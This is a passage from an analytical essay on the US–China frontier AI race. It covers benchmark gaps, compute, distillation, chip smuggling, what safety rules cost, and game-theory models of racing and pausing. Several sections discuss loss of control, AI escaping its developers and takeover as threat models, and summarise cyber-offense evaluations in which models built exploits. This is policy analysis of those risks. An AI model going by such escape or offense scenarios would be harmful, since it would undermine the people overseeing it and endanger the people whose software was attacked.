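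Moonshot then announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and many people concluded that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that Kimi had beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking, at 40 percent lower cost. The independent tester Artificial Analysis placed Kimi K3 behind only two American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI". Four months later, the coverage had reversed, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put China's possible lag at up to nine months.

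### Why the race can look like a dead heat

Some of the disagreement comes from the use of different units. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap in October at around 3 percent, "the lowest on record". Stanford's 2026 AI Index had already put it at 2.7 percent in April, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures of 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. These percentages cannot all belong to the same series, and none of them measures the lead in time.

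At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 on Epoch's index and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3. At 14 points a year, that gap amounts to more than seven months. It is also less than 6 percent of the higher score, but that percentage is not meaningful because the index has no natural zero.

The choice of test matters even more. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 contain both a dead heat and a wide American lead:

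| Test (scores in percent) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025, school mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, public software tasks | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench, private software tasks | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench, building software attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

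Scores on the mathematics test are too close to the maximum for any model to be clearly ahead. On PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another language, the best American model scored almost twice as high as GLM-5.2. CAISI wrote PortBench and has not published it, so developers could not have trained on its questions. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on this private test. CAISI is an American agency and might have chosen tests that favour American models, but a private test is still a better guide than a developer's own selection. By scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for it, and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

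Long tasks also reveal differences between models that look equal on short ones. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3 in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step network attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate set of 41 tasks, the leading American models built full exploits in 20, and neither Chinese model built any.

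The size of the lead also depends on whether it is measured from a model's release or from when its developer first had it. In *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum exchange, one commenter put the gap below two months. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, and it scored 54 on Artificial Analysis's index, one point more than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Another commenter replied that Anthropic already had its stronger Mythos model in February but hadn't released it, so the gap was nearer six months. This matters for premise 3 because, if AI helps to build better AI, the lead that counts is the one between the models companies use internally, which no outsider measures.

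A country can be months behind at the frontier and still win customers, since most customers don't need the most capable models. The Washington think tank CNAS puts China three to 12 months behind, but also finds Chinese models selling for as little as a seventeenth of the price of American equivalents, according to a Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy.

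The House committees conclude that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. Their main example is a Zhipu (Z.ai) model that, in September 2026, could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's American developer had judged it too dangerous for general release five months earlier, so the lag was only about a month shorter than the assumed lead. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had found open-weight models four to five months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months in 2025, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the lag at six to seven months in October. The committees are more convincing about the consequences, because five months is very little time to repair the world's software before anyone can download a model that attacks it. Epoch's researchers had GLM-5.3 break into six recent versions of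 the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

### The gap in compute

The American lead in chips is much larger and steadier. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to a report from Taiwan, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China's share of the chips, about 18 percent, is larger than its share of compute, but it depends more on weak chips.

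Epoch derives these figures mainly from customs records, because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. This method can miss chips that Chinese companies use. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count as Malaysian, smuggled chips count toward whichever country the paperwork lists as their destination, and chips that China makes and packages at home may not be counted at all. The totals also combine the compute for training new models with the compute for serving customers, so a country with many more users needs many more chips to have the same amount left for training.

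Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If that is roughly right, a sevenfold advantage should produce a longer lead than four to nine months, and Chinese companies are closing about half of the expected gap by some means other than their own chips.

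### How the lead erodes

Part of the explanation is ordinary publication. Alexander thinks most advances in training methods quickly spread from one country to the other, or get stolen. American companies also give some models away. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, so anyone, including Chinese developers, could study and adapt them.

Distillation lets a developer copy abilities that another company meant to keep to itself, by training on the stronger model's answers without needing its weights. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee report that federal investigators found large Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. The committees believe that much of China's apparent progress depends on this practice. They also found that American firms help supply the data used to train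 Chinese models, so Americans profit from some of the transfer.

How much distillation explains is still in dispute. The Decoder suggests that it may account for Kimi K3's odd mix of strong results on common benchmarks and weak results on long attacks, because a copied model might learn its teacher's answers but not its persistence. That is plausible, but the results would look the same if the company had tuned the model for popular benchmarks or lacked the compute for long training exercises.

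Theft of model weights would be worse, since the thief would get everything at once. The essayist Rohit Krishnan, replying to Alexander in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, doubts that espionage drives Chinese innovation now. He points out that model weights are worth billions and companies already guard them accordingly.

Chinese companies also get chips from abroad. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Mismatched trade records can have innocent causes, so the gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't show how many chips were smuggled. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in Southeast Asia without smuggling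 chips.

Because of these leaks, whatever the leader discovers reaches the follower a few months later, so faster American progress improves Chinese models too. Epoch's figures fit this account, because China's lag stayed at a matter of months from 2023 to 2025 while both countries' models improved enormously. The figures would also fit two countries improving independently at similar rates. But if leaks are the main reason the lag has stayed short, racing adds less to the American lead than it seems to, and slowing down would reduce the lead by less. The United States could also lengthen its lead by plugging leaks, without training models any faster.

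### Export controls

The chip controls that began in October 2022 have clearly hurt China. Alexander says Chinese companies have trained on American chips they stockpiled before the rules or smuggled in afterwards. He thinks Chinese chipmakers will need a decade or more to catch up. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research that finds China more exposed than the United States to chip supply disruptions. Enforcement has been thin. Alexander says the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the rules, has a budget of about $50 million a year for chips, which experts consider too little to stop the smuggling.

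Pressure on Chinese developers increased in November 2026 and extended beyond chips. Ahmed attributes the growing lag partly to export controls and partly to a crackdown on distillation. In reports that month, the House committees recommended that Washington penalize illicit extraction from American models, share information about threats and set lasting rules with allies. They also want an American open-weight model that can compete on price. Their proposals treat access to American models as something to control, as earlier rules did with access to American chips.

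### What safety rules would cost

Alexander's essay contains the best-known estimate of how much safety rules would cost the lead. He wrote it in 2025, about rules such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which make the largest developers publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for catastrophic abilities. His calculation runs as follows:

1. The United States has about ten times China's compute.
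2. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company pays higher salaries, so he allows $25 million for the same work.
3. Training a model such as GPT-6 might cost $25 billion to $75 billion. Testing therefore adds a tenth of a percent at most.
4. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1 percent all told.
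5. The next round of demands, outside audits and location checks on chips, might add another 1 percent.

If safety measures raise the cost of training by 2 percent, the same budget buys a training run smaller by a factor of 1.02, which reduces the tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold.

His own conversion gives the loss in time. If a tenfold advantage is worth 12 to 24 months, and each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, then a cost increase of *c* uses up log₁₀(1 + *c*) of those months. Alexander considers the possibility that he is wrong by a factor of ten, and that ten such burdens pile up. The same formula covers those cases, if the costs simply add:

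| Added cost of training | Advantage left | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| 10 percent | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| 100 percent (ten burdens of 10 percent) | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |

The delay in the middle row is still small compared with a lead of several months. The delay in the bottom row would use up most of that lead, so the conclusion holds despite one large error but not several at once.

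Alexander compares the costs of safety rules with the effects of chip policy, using projections for 2026 from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The United States would add 31 times as much compute as China without smuggling, or ten times as much with smuggling at the usual rate. If Washington allowed sales of advanced chips, the ratio would fall to about 1.7. These ratios cover only the compute added in one year, so they overstate how fast the balance in total compute would shift. Even so, a fall from 31 to 1.7 divides the advantage by 18, while a 2 percent safety cost divides it by 1.02. Alexander concludes that people who oppose safety rules because of China, yet want to sell it chips, cannot have worked through the numbers. Some of them argue that sales keep China dependent on American technology, but he replies that China would use the chips and develop its own anyway.

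He also thinks safety rules might lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes companies disclose how they secure unreleased model weights, and location checks on chips would expose smugglers. Modest rules now could also prevent a panicked overreaction after an accident. The disclosure argument is the weakest of these, because requiring a company to describe its security doesn't require the company to improve it.

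### Krishnan's reply

Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's points but rejects his conclusion. He argues that a company can't calculate the cost of safety work separately, because evaluators, lawyers and approvals slow down everyone who has to coordinate with them. His example is Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, work in the legal department. He believes they strain the business by far more than that percentage. He adds that rules tend to accumulate, and that young researchers may avoid companies with a lot of compliance work.

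Krishnan's Facebook example shows that a share of costs can mislead, but he doesn't measure the true burden, and he grants that Facebook presumably finds its lawyers worth having. He also slightly misdescribes Alexander's 1 percent estimate, which already includes staff and delay. That estimate rests on guesses by unnamed people at the companies. A reader with friends in AI research disputed the point about talent, writing that most of them wanted to build AGI with some care and that many had moved to Anthropic.

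Krishnan is more convincing when he says that the answer depends on the rule and on how fast AI progresses. He supports chip embargoes, whistleblower protection and testing before release. He worries more about laws that burden the businesses and schools that use AI. Alexander shares that worry, and cites Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination as one that could do real damage to deployment, which a compute advantage would not make up for.

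### Delay, and the case of a pause

For some safety rules, the amount a company spends to comply doesn't show how much of its lead it would lose. Suppose the lead is six months, a company finishes four models a year, and the law requires three weeks of testing for each. If engineers can use the new model during testing, customers wait three weeks and research hardly slows. If nobody may use it until testing ends, and each model helps build the next, the company loses 12 weeks a year for the same testing budget. A rival that kept its own pace would then close the six-month lead in a little over two years.

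This is a serious gap in the 2 percent estimate, because the strongest proposals now concern what companies do internally. Amodei's proposed speed limits on AI that improves itself would deliberately slow research. How much they slow it would depend on how strict the limits are, which can't be estimated from a testing budget.

A pause would use up much more of the lead than a 2 percent measure. If the United States stopped alone for six months and China continued at full speed, the pause would use up most of a seven-month lead and all of a five-month one. A one-year pause would be longer than nearly every recent estimate of the lead. Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to learn from during a pause, and American companies could keep building data centres, which would help them regain the lead afterwards. Neither guarantees that the lead would survive. Alexander notes that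 most advocates of a pause, including the campaign group Pause AI, want a mutual one under a treaty. That answers the charge against Pause AI, but premise 3 remains a good objection to a long pause by one country.

### What the answer depends on

The effect of a rule on the American lead is a separate question from whether the rule would do good if the lead stayed the same. Only the effect on the lead concerns China, and it turns on a handful of facts that people often leave unstated:

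- **The lead inside the companies.** Public comparisons can miss several months of unreleased work on either side.
- **The speed of progress.** If AI begins to improve itself, Krishnan reasons, every month matters in a close race, so even a rule that costs a few weeks could do harm. He allows that a six-month delay might still be fine if the American advantage in compute is durable and the quality of models matters more than their deployment.
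- **What the rule holds up.** Publishing a safety policy delays almost nothing, while a ban on using an untested model for research delays every later model.
- **How closely China follows.** The more its companies depend on American discoveries, the less lead an American slowdown gives away.
- **Chips.** Alexander expects China to solve its shortage in the 2030s. A rule that costs the United States little while it has seven times the compute could cost it the lead once the two countries are level.

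## If the premises were true, would racing follow?

The motive for racing comes from premises 1 and 4, that the most capable AI will bring decisive national power and that a Chinese lead would be worse than the added risk of an accident. Even if both are true, the best choice for the United States also depends on how China would respond and how likely the winner is to lose control of what it builds. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, makes it possible to see how much each factor matters.

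### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Most arguments for racing treat the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect, although both would do better if neither did. In a stag hunt, by contrast, each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who doubts that his partner will help does better to hunt a rabbit alone.

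*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, works out when the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it isn't. In its model, two countries can each build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks) or pause. If neither builds it, nothing changes. A country that builds it either keeps control and wins, or loses control and causes a catastrophe for both. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first.

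Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9. In each cell below, the first number is the American payoff and the second the Chinese one. With a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, the game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0, 0 | −1.40, 0.50 |
| **US races** | 0.50, −1.40 | −0.45, −0.45 |

If China pauses, the United States gains 0.50 by racing. If China races, the United States loses 0.45 by racing and 1.40 by pausing. China faces the same choice, so both race and end up worse off than if both had paused.

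With a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, the same payoffs produce a stag hunt:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0, 0 | −2.60, −1.00 |
| **US races** | −1.00, −2.60 | −1.80, −1.80 |

If China pauses, racing now lowers the United States' payoff by 1.00, so a mutual pause is stable. A mutual race is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing.

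The switch comes at the probability of catastrophe where racing against a pausing rival has an expected value of zero. If winning has a value of W and catastrophe is a loss of D, that probability is W/(W + D). It is 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

Hunter Ash, a commentator quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, thinks the probability would have to be "well north of 50%". He argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. A country that has paused therefore cannot retaliate once its rival succeeds. He is right about retaliation, but his 50 percent holds only if winning is at least as good as catastrophe is bad. One reader of the essay thought winning might be worth that much, for instance to a leader who expects superintelligence to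 extend his life. The author doubted that government officials think this way.

The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to China, so Premise 4 gives the United States no reason to break a pause that China is keeping. But the worse losing would be, the more confident the United States must be that China is pausing. With the payoffs in the stag hunt above, pausing is the better choice if the chance that China pauses is more than 44 percent. If losing were as bad as catastrophe, that chance would have to be more than 80 percent. The required chance is also higher when the risk of catastrophe is near the threshold. With an 11 percent risk and the original payoffs, it is about 90 percent. A mutual pause is therefore possible in a stag hunt, but it can still fail for lack of trust, and much depends on whether each side could verify that the other was pausing.

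The stakes matter more if restraint only means going slower. In the model of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, one of the two countries is certain to develop AGI. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Coming first is worth A and coming second B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A cautious country facing an accelerating rival still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore pays if

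(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If x is 0.3 and coming first is worth 10 more than coming second, accelerating is the better choice as long as the shared danger reduces the payoff by less than 2. The worse a Chinese lead would be, the lower B is and the more attractive racing becomes. In the August essay, nobody wins if both countries pause, whereas in this model one country still comes first when both are cautious. Premise 4 is therefore a better argument against safety rules that slow both countries down than against a mutual halt.

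Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because both sides have longer to profit from steady progress and to punish a rival that speeds up. Short timelines weaken this incentive to cooperate. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) includes existential risks that accumulate on the way to AGI and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

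### The security dilemma

Two countries can also end up racing when neither wants to win. In a security dilemma, one country's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe. The other responds in kind, and both may end up less secure. Abraham and colleagues, following the political scientist Robert Jervis, note that this is most likely when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. AI is close to the worst case, because people can use a model that finds software flaws either to fix them or to exploit them.

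The essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* describes the misunderstanding: "What one considers reasonable hedging appears to others as aggression." In 2024 Amodei called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He meant this as protection against authoritarian states, but a Chinese planner would be unlikely to find it reassuring.

AI also makes it harder for rivals to agree on who is ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that planes and missiles can be counted, while estimates of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. They doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but warn that American talk of a race could push it into one. Premise 2 would then become true because Americans had acted on it.

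### Racing to the Precipice

The tables above treat the chance of catastrophe as fixed, but a developer can lower it by taking more care, and a race puts pressure on developers to take less. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. At e = 0, a team values a rival's safe success as much as its own, and at e = 1, it considers that success as bad as a disaster.

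Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by d. The leader's choice of safety then follows in a few steps:

1. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it only by dropping its own safety just below s − d.
2. Overtaking is worth about s − d to the follower, because that is its chance of a safe success.
3. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), which is the leader's chance of a safe success multiplied by what that success is worth to the follower.
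4. The follower holds back if s(1 − e) is at least s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.
5. The leader takes as much safety as it can without tempting the follower, so it chooses s = min(1, d/e).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.3, it produces these results:

| Hostility (e) | Leader's safety level (s) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
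| 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

These percentages are not forecasts. The formula measures a lead as the amount of caution a team could add and still draw level, so nobody can plug in the actual American lead, which is several months.

The formula partly supports the case for a longer American lead, because the leader in this model uses its lead to take more precautions. But halving hostility improves safety as much as doubling the lead. A policy such as chip controls may both lengthen the lead and increase hostility, and if it doubled both, safety would not change. The lead also has to be in capability, because a team that gets ahead by dropping precautions has already given up the safety that the lead was supposed to provide.

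Premise 4 enters the model as e, the gap between winning and losing divided by the gap between winning and catastrophe. With the payoffs used earlier (1 for winning, −1 for losing and −9 for catastrophe), those gaps are 2 and 10, so e is 0.2, and a lead of 0.2 would be enough for complete safety. If a Chinese victory were as bad as human extinction, e would be 1, and the same lead would leave an 80 percent risk of disaster. In this model, believing the strongest form of premise 4 is dangerous because it makes a team more willing to risk catastrophe to avoid losing.

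### Why knowing more can be dangerous

The most surprising result in *Racing to the Precipice* is that information can raise the risk. Take two bitter rivals (e = 1) whose capabilities could each lie anywhere between 0 and 2. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

- Zero, if neither team knows any capability, even its own.
- 33 percent, if each team knows only its own.
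- 42 percent, if both teams know both.

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, gains too little from cutting safety, because a small cut probably wouldn't decide the race. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. If both teams' capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival has to cut safety even if both teams are strong. However, sharing all capabilities can be safer than each team knowing only its own when hostility is low and capability matters little to the outcome.

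The number of teams also matters. With the same hostility and range of capabilities, and no team knowing its position, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60 percent. American companies compete with each other as well as with Chinese ones, so some of this pressure is domestic. A rule that bound every American developer could reduce it without China's agreement.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, view information more favourably. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may find that one is far ahead and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. In their model, public knowledge of capabilities is usually less risky than private knowledge, unless the race is so decisive that a small edge in performance almost guarantees victory. *Racing to the Precipice* models the most decisive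 race possible, in which the highest score always wins, so the two results disagree less than they seem to.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also explain that overestimating a rival is dangerous because it leads a country to put too much into capability and too little into safety. The headlines about Kimi K3 erasing the American lead could encourage cuts to safety even if the lead was intact.

### When does the laggard gamble?

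Premise 2 is about how China would behave if it were behind. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a country that trails in a risky technology does not use it before catching up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. This finding does not cover a capable laggard in a highly hostile rivalry. It is also about deploying a technology before anyone has learned to make it safe, so it does not rule out a laggard developing the technology as fast as it can.

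Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each country's own interest. In their main version, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on expert surveys, and pausing carries none. The decisive quantity is the cost of catastrophe compared with the value of winning. If the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas give the following results for two equal rivals:

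- Below about 1.6 times the value of winning, both race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt.
- Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

Now suppose the race is unequal, and the leader would win nine times in ten if both sides behaved alike. If a catastrophe is between about 1.0 and 3.7 times as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Above that range, both pause. If the United States is the leader, this supports the fear that China would continue while the United States held back. But it doesn't follow that the United States should race too, because in this range the leader does better by pausing even while its rival races.

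In the paper, a country that "pauses" can still win, so the choice is closer to maximum safety versus haste than to stopping versus continuing. The assumption that pausing removes all risk also favours restraint. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, though anyone can check the mathematics.

A harder problem for the paper is that governments act on the danger they perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising, but their evidence is mostly Western: open letters, American polls, and the safety institutes that followed Britain's 2023 summit. The Chinese surveys described earlier show much more optimism. If Washington feared catastrophe and Beijing did not, Beijing would see a pause that appealed to Washington as a chance to get ahead.

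### How much worse would a Chinese lead be?

Aschenbrenner argues for racing while taking the danger of losing control seriously. He expects superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to nuclear weapons, and fears that a dictatorship could use it to make its rule permanent. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because a government that understood the danger would also see what it could gain by winning, and either side could break out of the agreement and win. He argues that a large lead would give the United States time to work on safety during the most dangerous period, and then let it negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

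This argument is stronger than the claim that safety can wait, because it explains how a lead could make safety work possible. Rendall and colleagues find several gaps in it. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its terms, or disarm it with acceptable losses. It would also have to use its lead to work on safety, although the Trump administration has so far shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. The last objection is the most damaging, because if nobody uses the lead for safety, racing only brings the dangerous moment closer.

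An AI that escapes control threatens both countries, whichever of them built it. This does not refute premise 4, but it raises the question of whether China winning would be worse than nobody winning. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which racing is still rational. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If Chinese dominance is as bad as extinction, racing is the less risky choice.

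The answer may change if Chinese dominance would be terrible but less bad than extinction. Suppose that China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control of its AI. American restraint then carries a 2 percent risk of extinction and an 18 percent risk of Chinese dominance, while racing carries a 10 percent risk of extinction. Leaving aside any gains from winning, racing is better only if Chinese dominance is more than 44 percent as bad as extinction.

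People have disagreed about that comparison for a long time. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control, much as some Americans in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who took the opposite view when considering the risk that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis". Extinction is permanent and past tyrannies have ended, but Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence could make a tyranny permanent too. Premise 4 is strongest if he is right.

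The comparison also depends on what an American victory would look like. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to overpower foreign armies would give the few people who controlled it the same advantage over everyone else in the United States. A company, a project leader or part of the security services could attempt a coup with a good chance of success. If the project were fast and secret, courts and Congress would have little chance to prevent this. American courts, elections and a free press are still real advantages over China's government, but the case for an American lead relies on them surviving the technology that is supposed to protect them.

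### Does power go to whoever is first?

Premise 1 assumes that inventing the most capable AI brings national power. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that power comes mainly from spreading a general-purpose technology through the economy, and that the country that invents it may not benefit most. Katzke and Futerman draw on Ding's work with Allan Dafoe on electricity and military power. They write that if AI follows the same pattern, a country can remain competitive without being at the frontier, because it can develop and adopt similar systems in time to keep rough military parity.

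On this view, a lead of several months at the frontier matters less than the years it takes to reorganise factories, hospitals and armies around AI. That would weaken the case for racing to superintelligence, though China would be no less of a competitor. China's AI+ plan aims at this kind of widespread adoption. Abraham and colleagues list the difference between American development and Chinese adoption among the things their model leaves out.

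The best reply is that AI, unlike electricity, could help improve itself. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow too fast for anyone to catch up by adoption. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this may already be visible in the use of coding agents to build new AI. They also cite sceptics who expect procurement, production and integration to delay the effects of even brilliant inventions. Both sides could be right for a while, since research could accelerate long before armies and factories do.

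A decisive military advantage would also have to overcome nuclear weapons. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing gets through. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat even efforts backed by superintelligence. If a country that is years behind can still destroy its rival's cities, coming second would be harmful but survivable. The strong form of premise 1 is probably weakest here, because a lead in software would have to let a country disarm a nuclear power before that power reacts.

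### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that these assumptions make a race self-defeating, because a country would have to get past three dangers to benefit from winning.

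War comes first. If an American project threatened to cancel China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to stop it before it finished, by cyberattack, sabotage or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories. The United States could avoid this in only three ways:

- **China does not understand what is at stake.** But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
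- **The project stays secret.** That is unlikely for an undertaking that needs enormous amounts of power, chips and staff.
- **China thinks it can win.** Then the race is close, and the comfortable lead that was supposed to pay for safety does not exist.

The possibility of spying further weakens the case for racing. If China can steal American AI research, the United States gains little by paying for it. If China can't steal the research, its remaining way to keep up is to attack.

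A country that avoided war would still have to control its AI. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate the chance of failure, but they argue that it is higher if AI can provide a decisive advantage. If AI improved slowly, other countries could keep up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very fast jump in capability. Such a jump would leave little time to develop new methods of control, and the old ones might not work on a much more capable system. A system that could defeat every army would also do the most damage if it escaped. The third danger is the concentration of power at home described above.

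They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their name for a stag hunt. They write that any non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or political collapse would make both countries prefer mutual restraint. But the formula behind the earlier tables shows that a small chance is enough only if the catastrophe is far worse than victory is good. Their broader point, that pursuing a weapon is more dangerous the more overwhelming it promises to be, still holds.

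The prediction of war is the least certain part. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that had fallen behind regularly fought the leader, but the players were not risking their own cities. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless computing, especially while many politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they add that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Cuba, and that a country might see an obvious explosion in a rival's AI capabilities as a similar threat.

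The trap applies more strongly to Aschenbrenner's argument than to the more modest one. If the United States aims to stay ahead in technology generally, without seeking decisive superiority, it does not threaten China's survival and gives China much less reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman accept that this modest aim need not include a race to superintelligence. It also does not justify taking extreme risks with safety, since coming second would not be fatal.

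### Does a close race call for a truce?

When DeepSeek's R1 seemed to bring China level with the US in early 2025, many Americans concluded that their country should race harder. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, an article for the national security site Lawfare, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued that parity was a reason to cooperate instead. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the rival ten miles away, might reasonably run, but two runners who start side by side should agree to cancel the race if they can.

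Goldstein and Salib argue that when rivals are roughly level, each faces a serious possibility of losing, so a risk-averse country should value the race less, and a truce more, than it would with a safe lead. By cooperating, both countries would give up the chance of world dominance but could still get the medical and economic benefits of AI. Goldstein and Salib suggest a joint laboratory run by an American and a Chinese chief executive, which would give both countries the best systems at the same time.

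They also answer the objection that AI races have "momentum", meaning that each step ahead is worth more than the last. In such a race, they argue, the leader has the most reason to invest, while rivals who are level gain least from the next step and can cancel out each other's efforts. This is less convincing than the footrace. If small leads grow, each of two level rivals has a strong reason to pull away and has to trust the other not to try.

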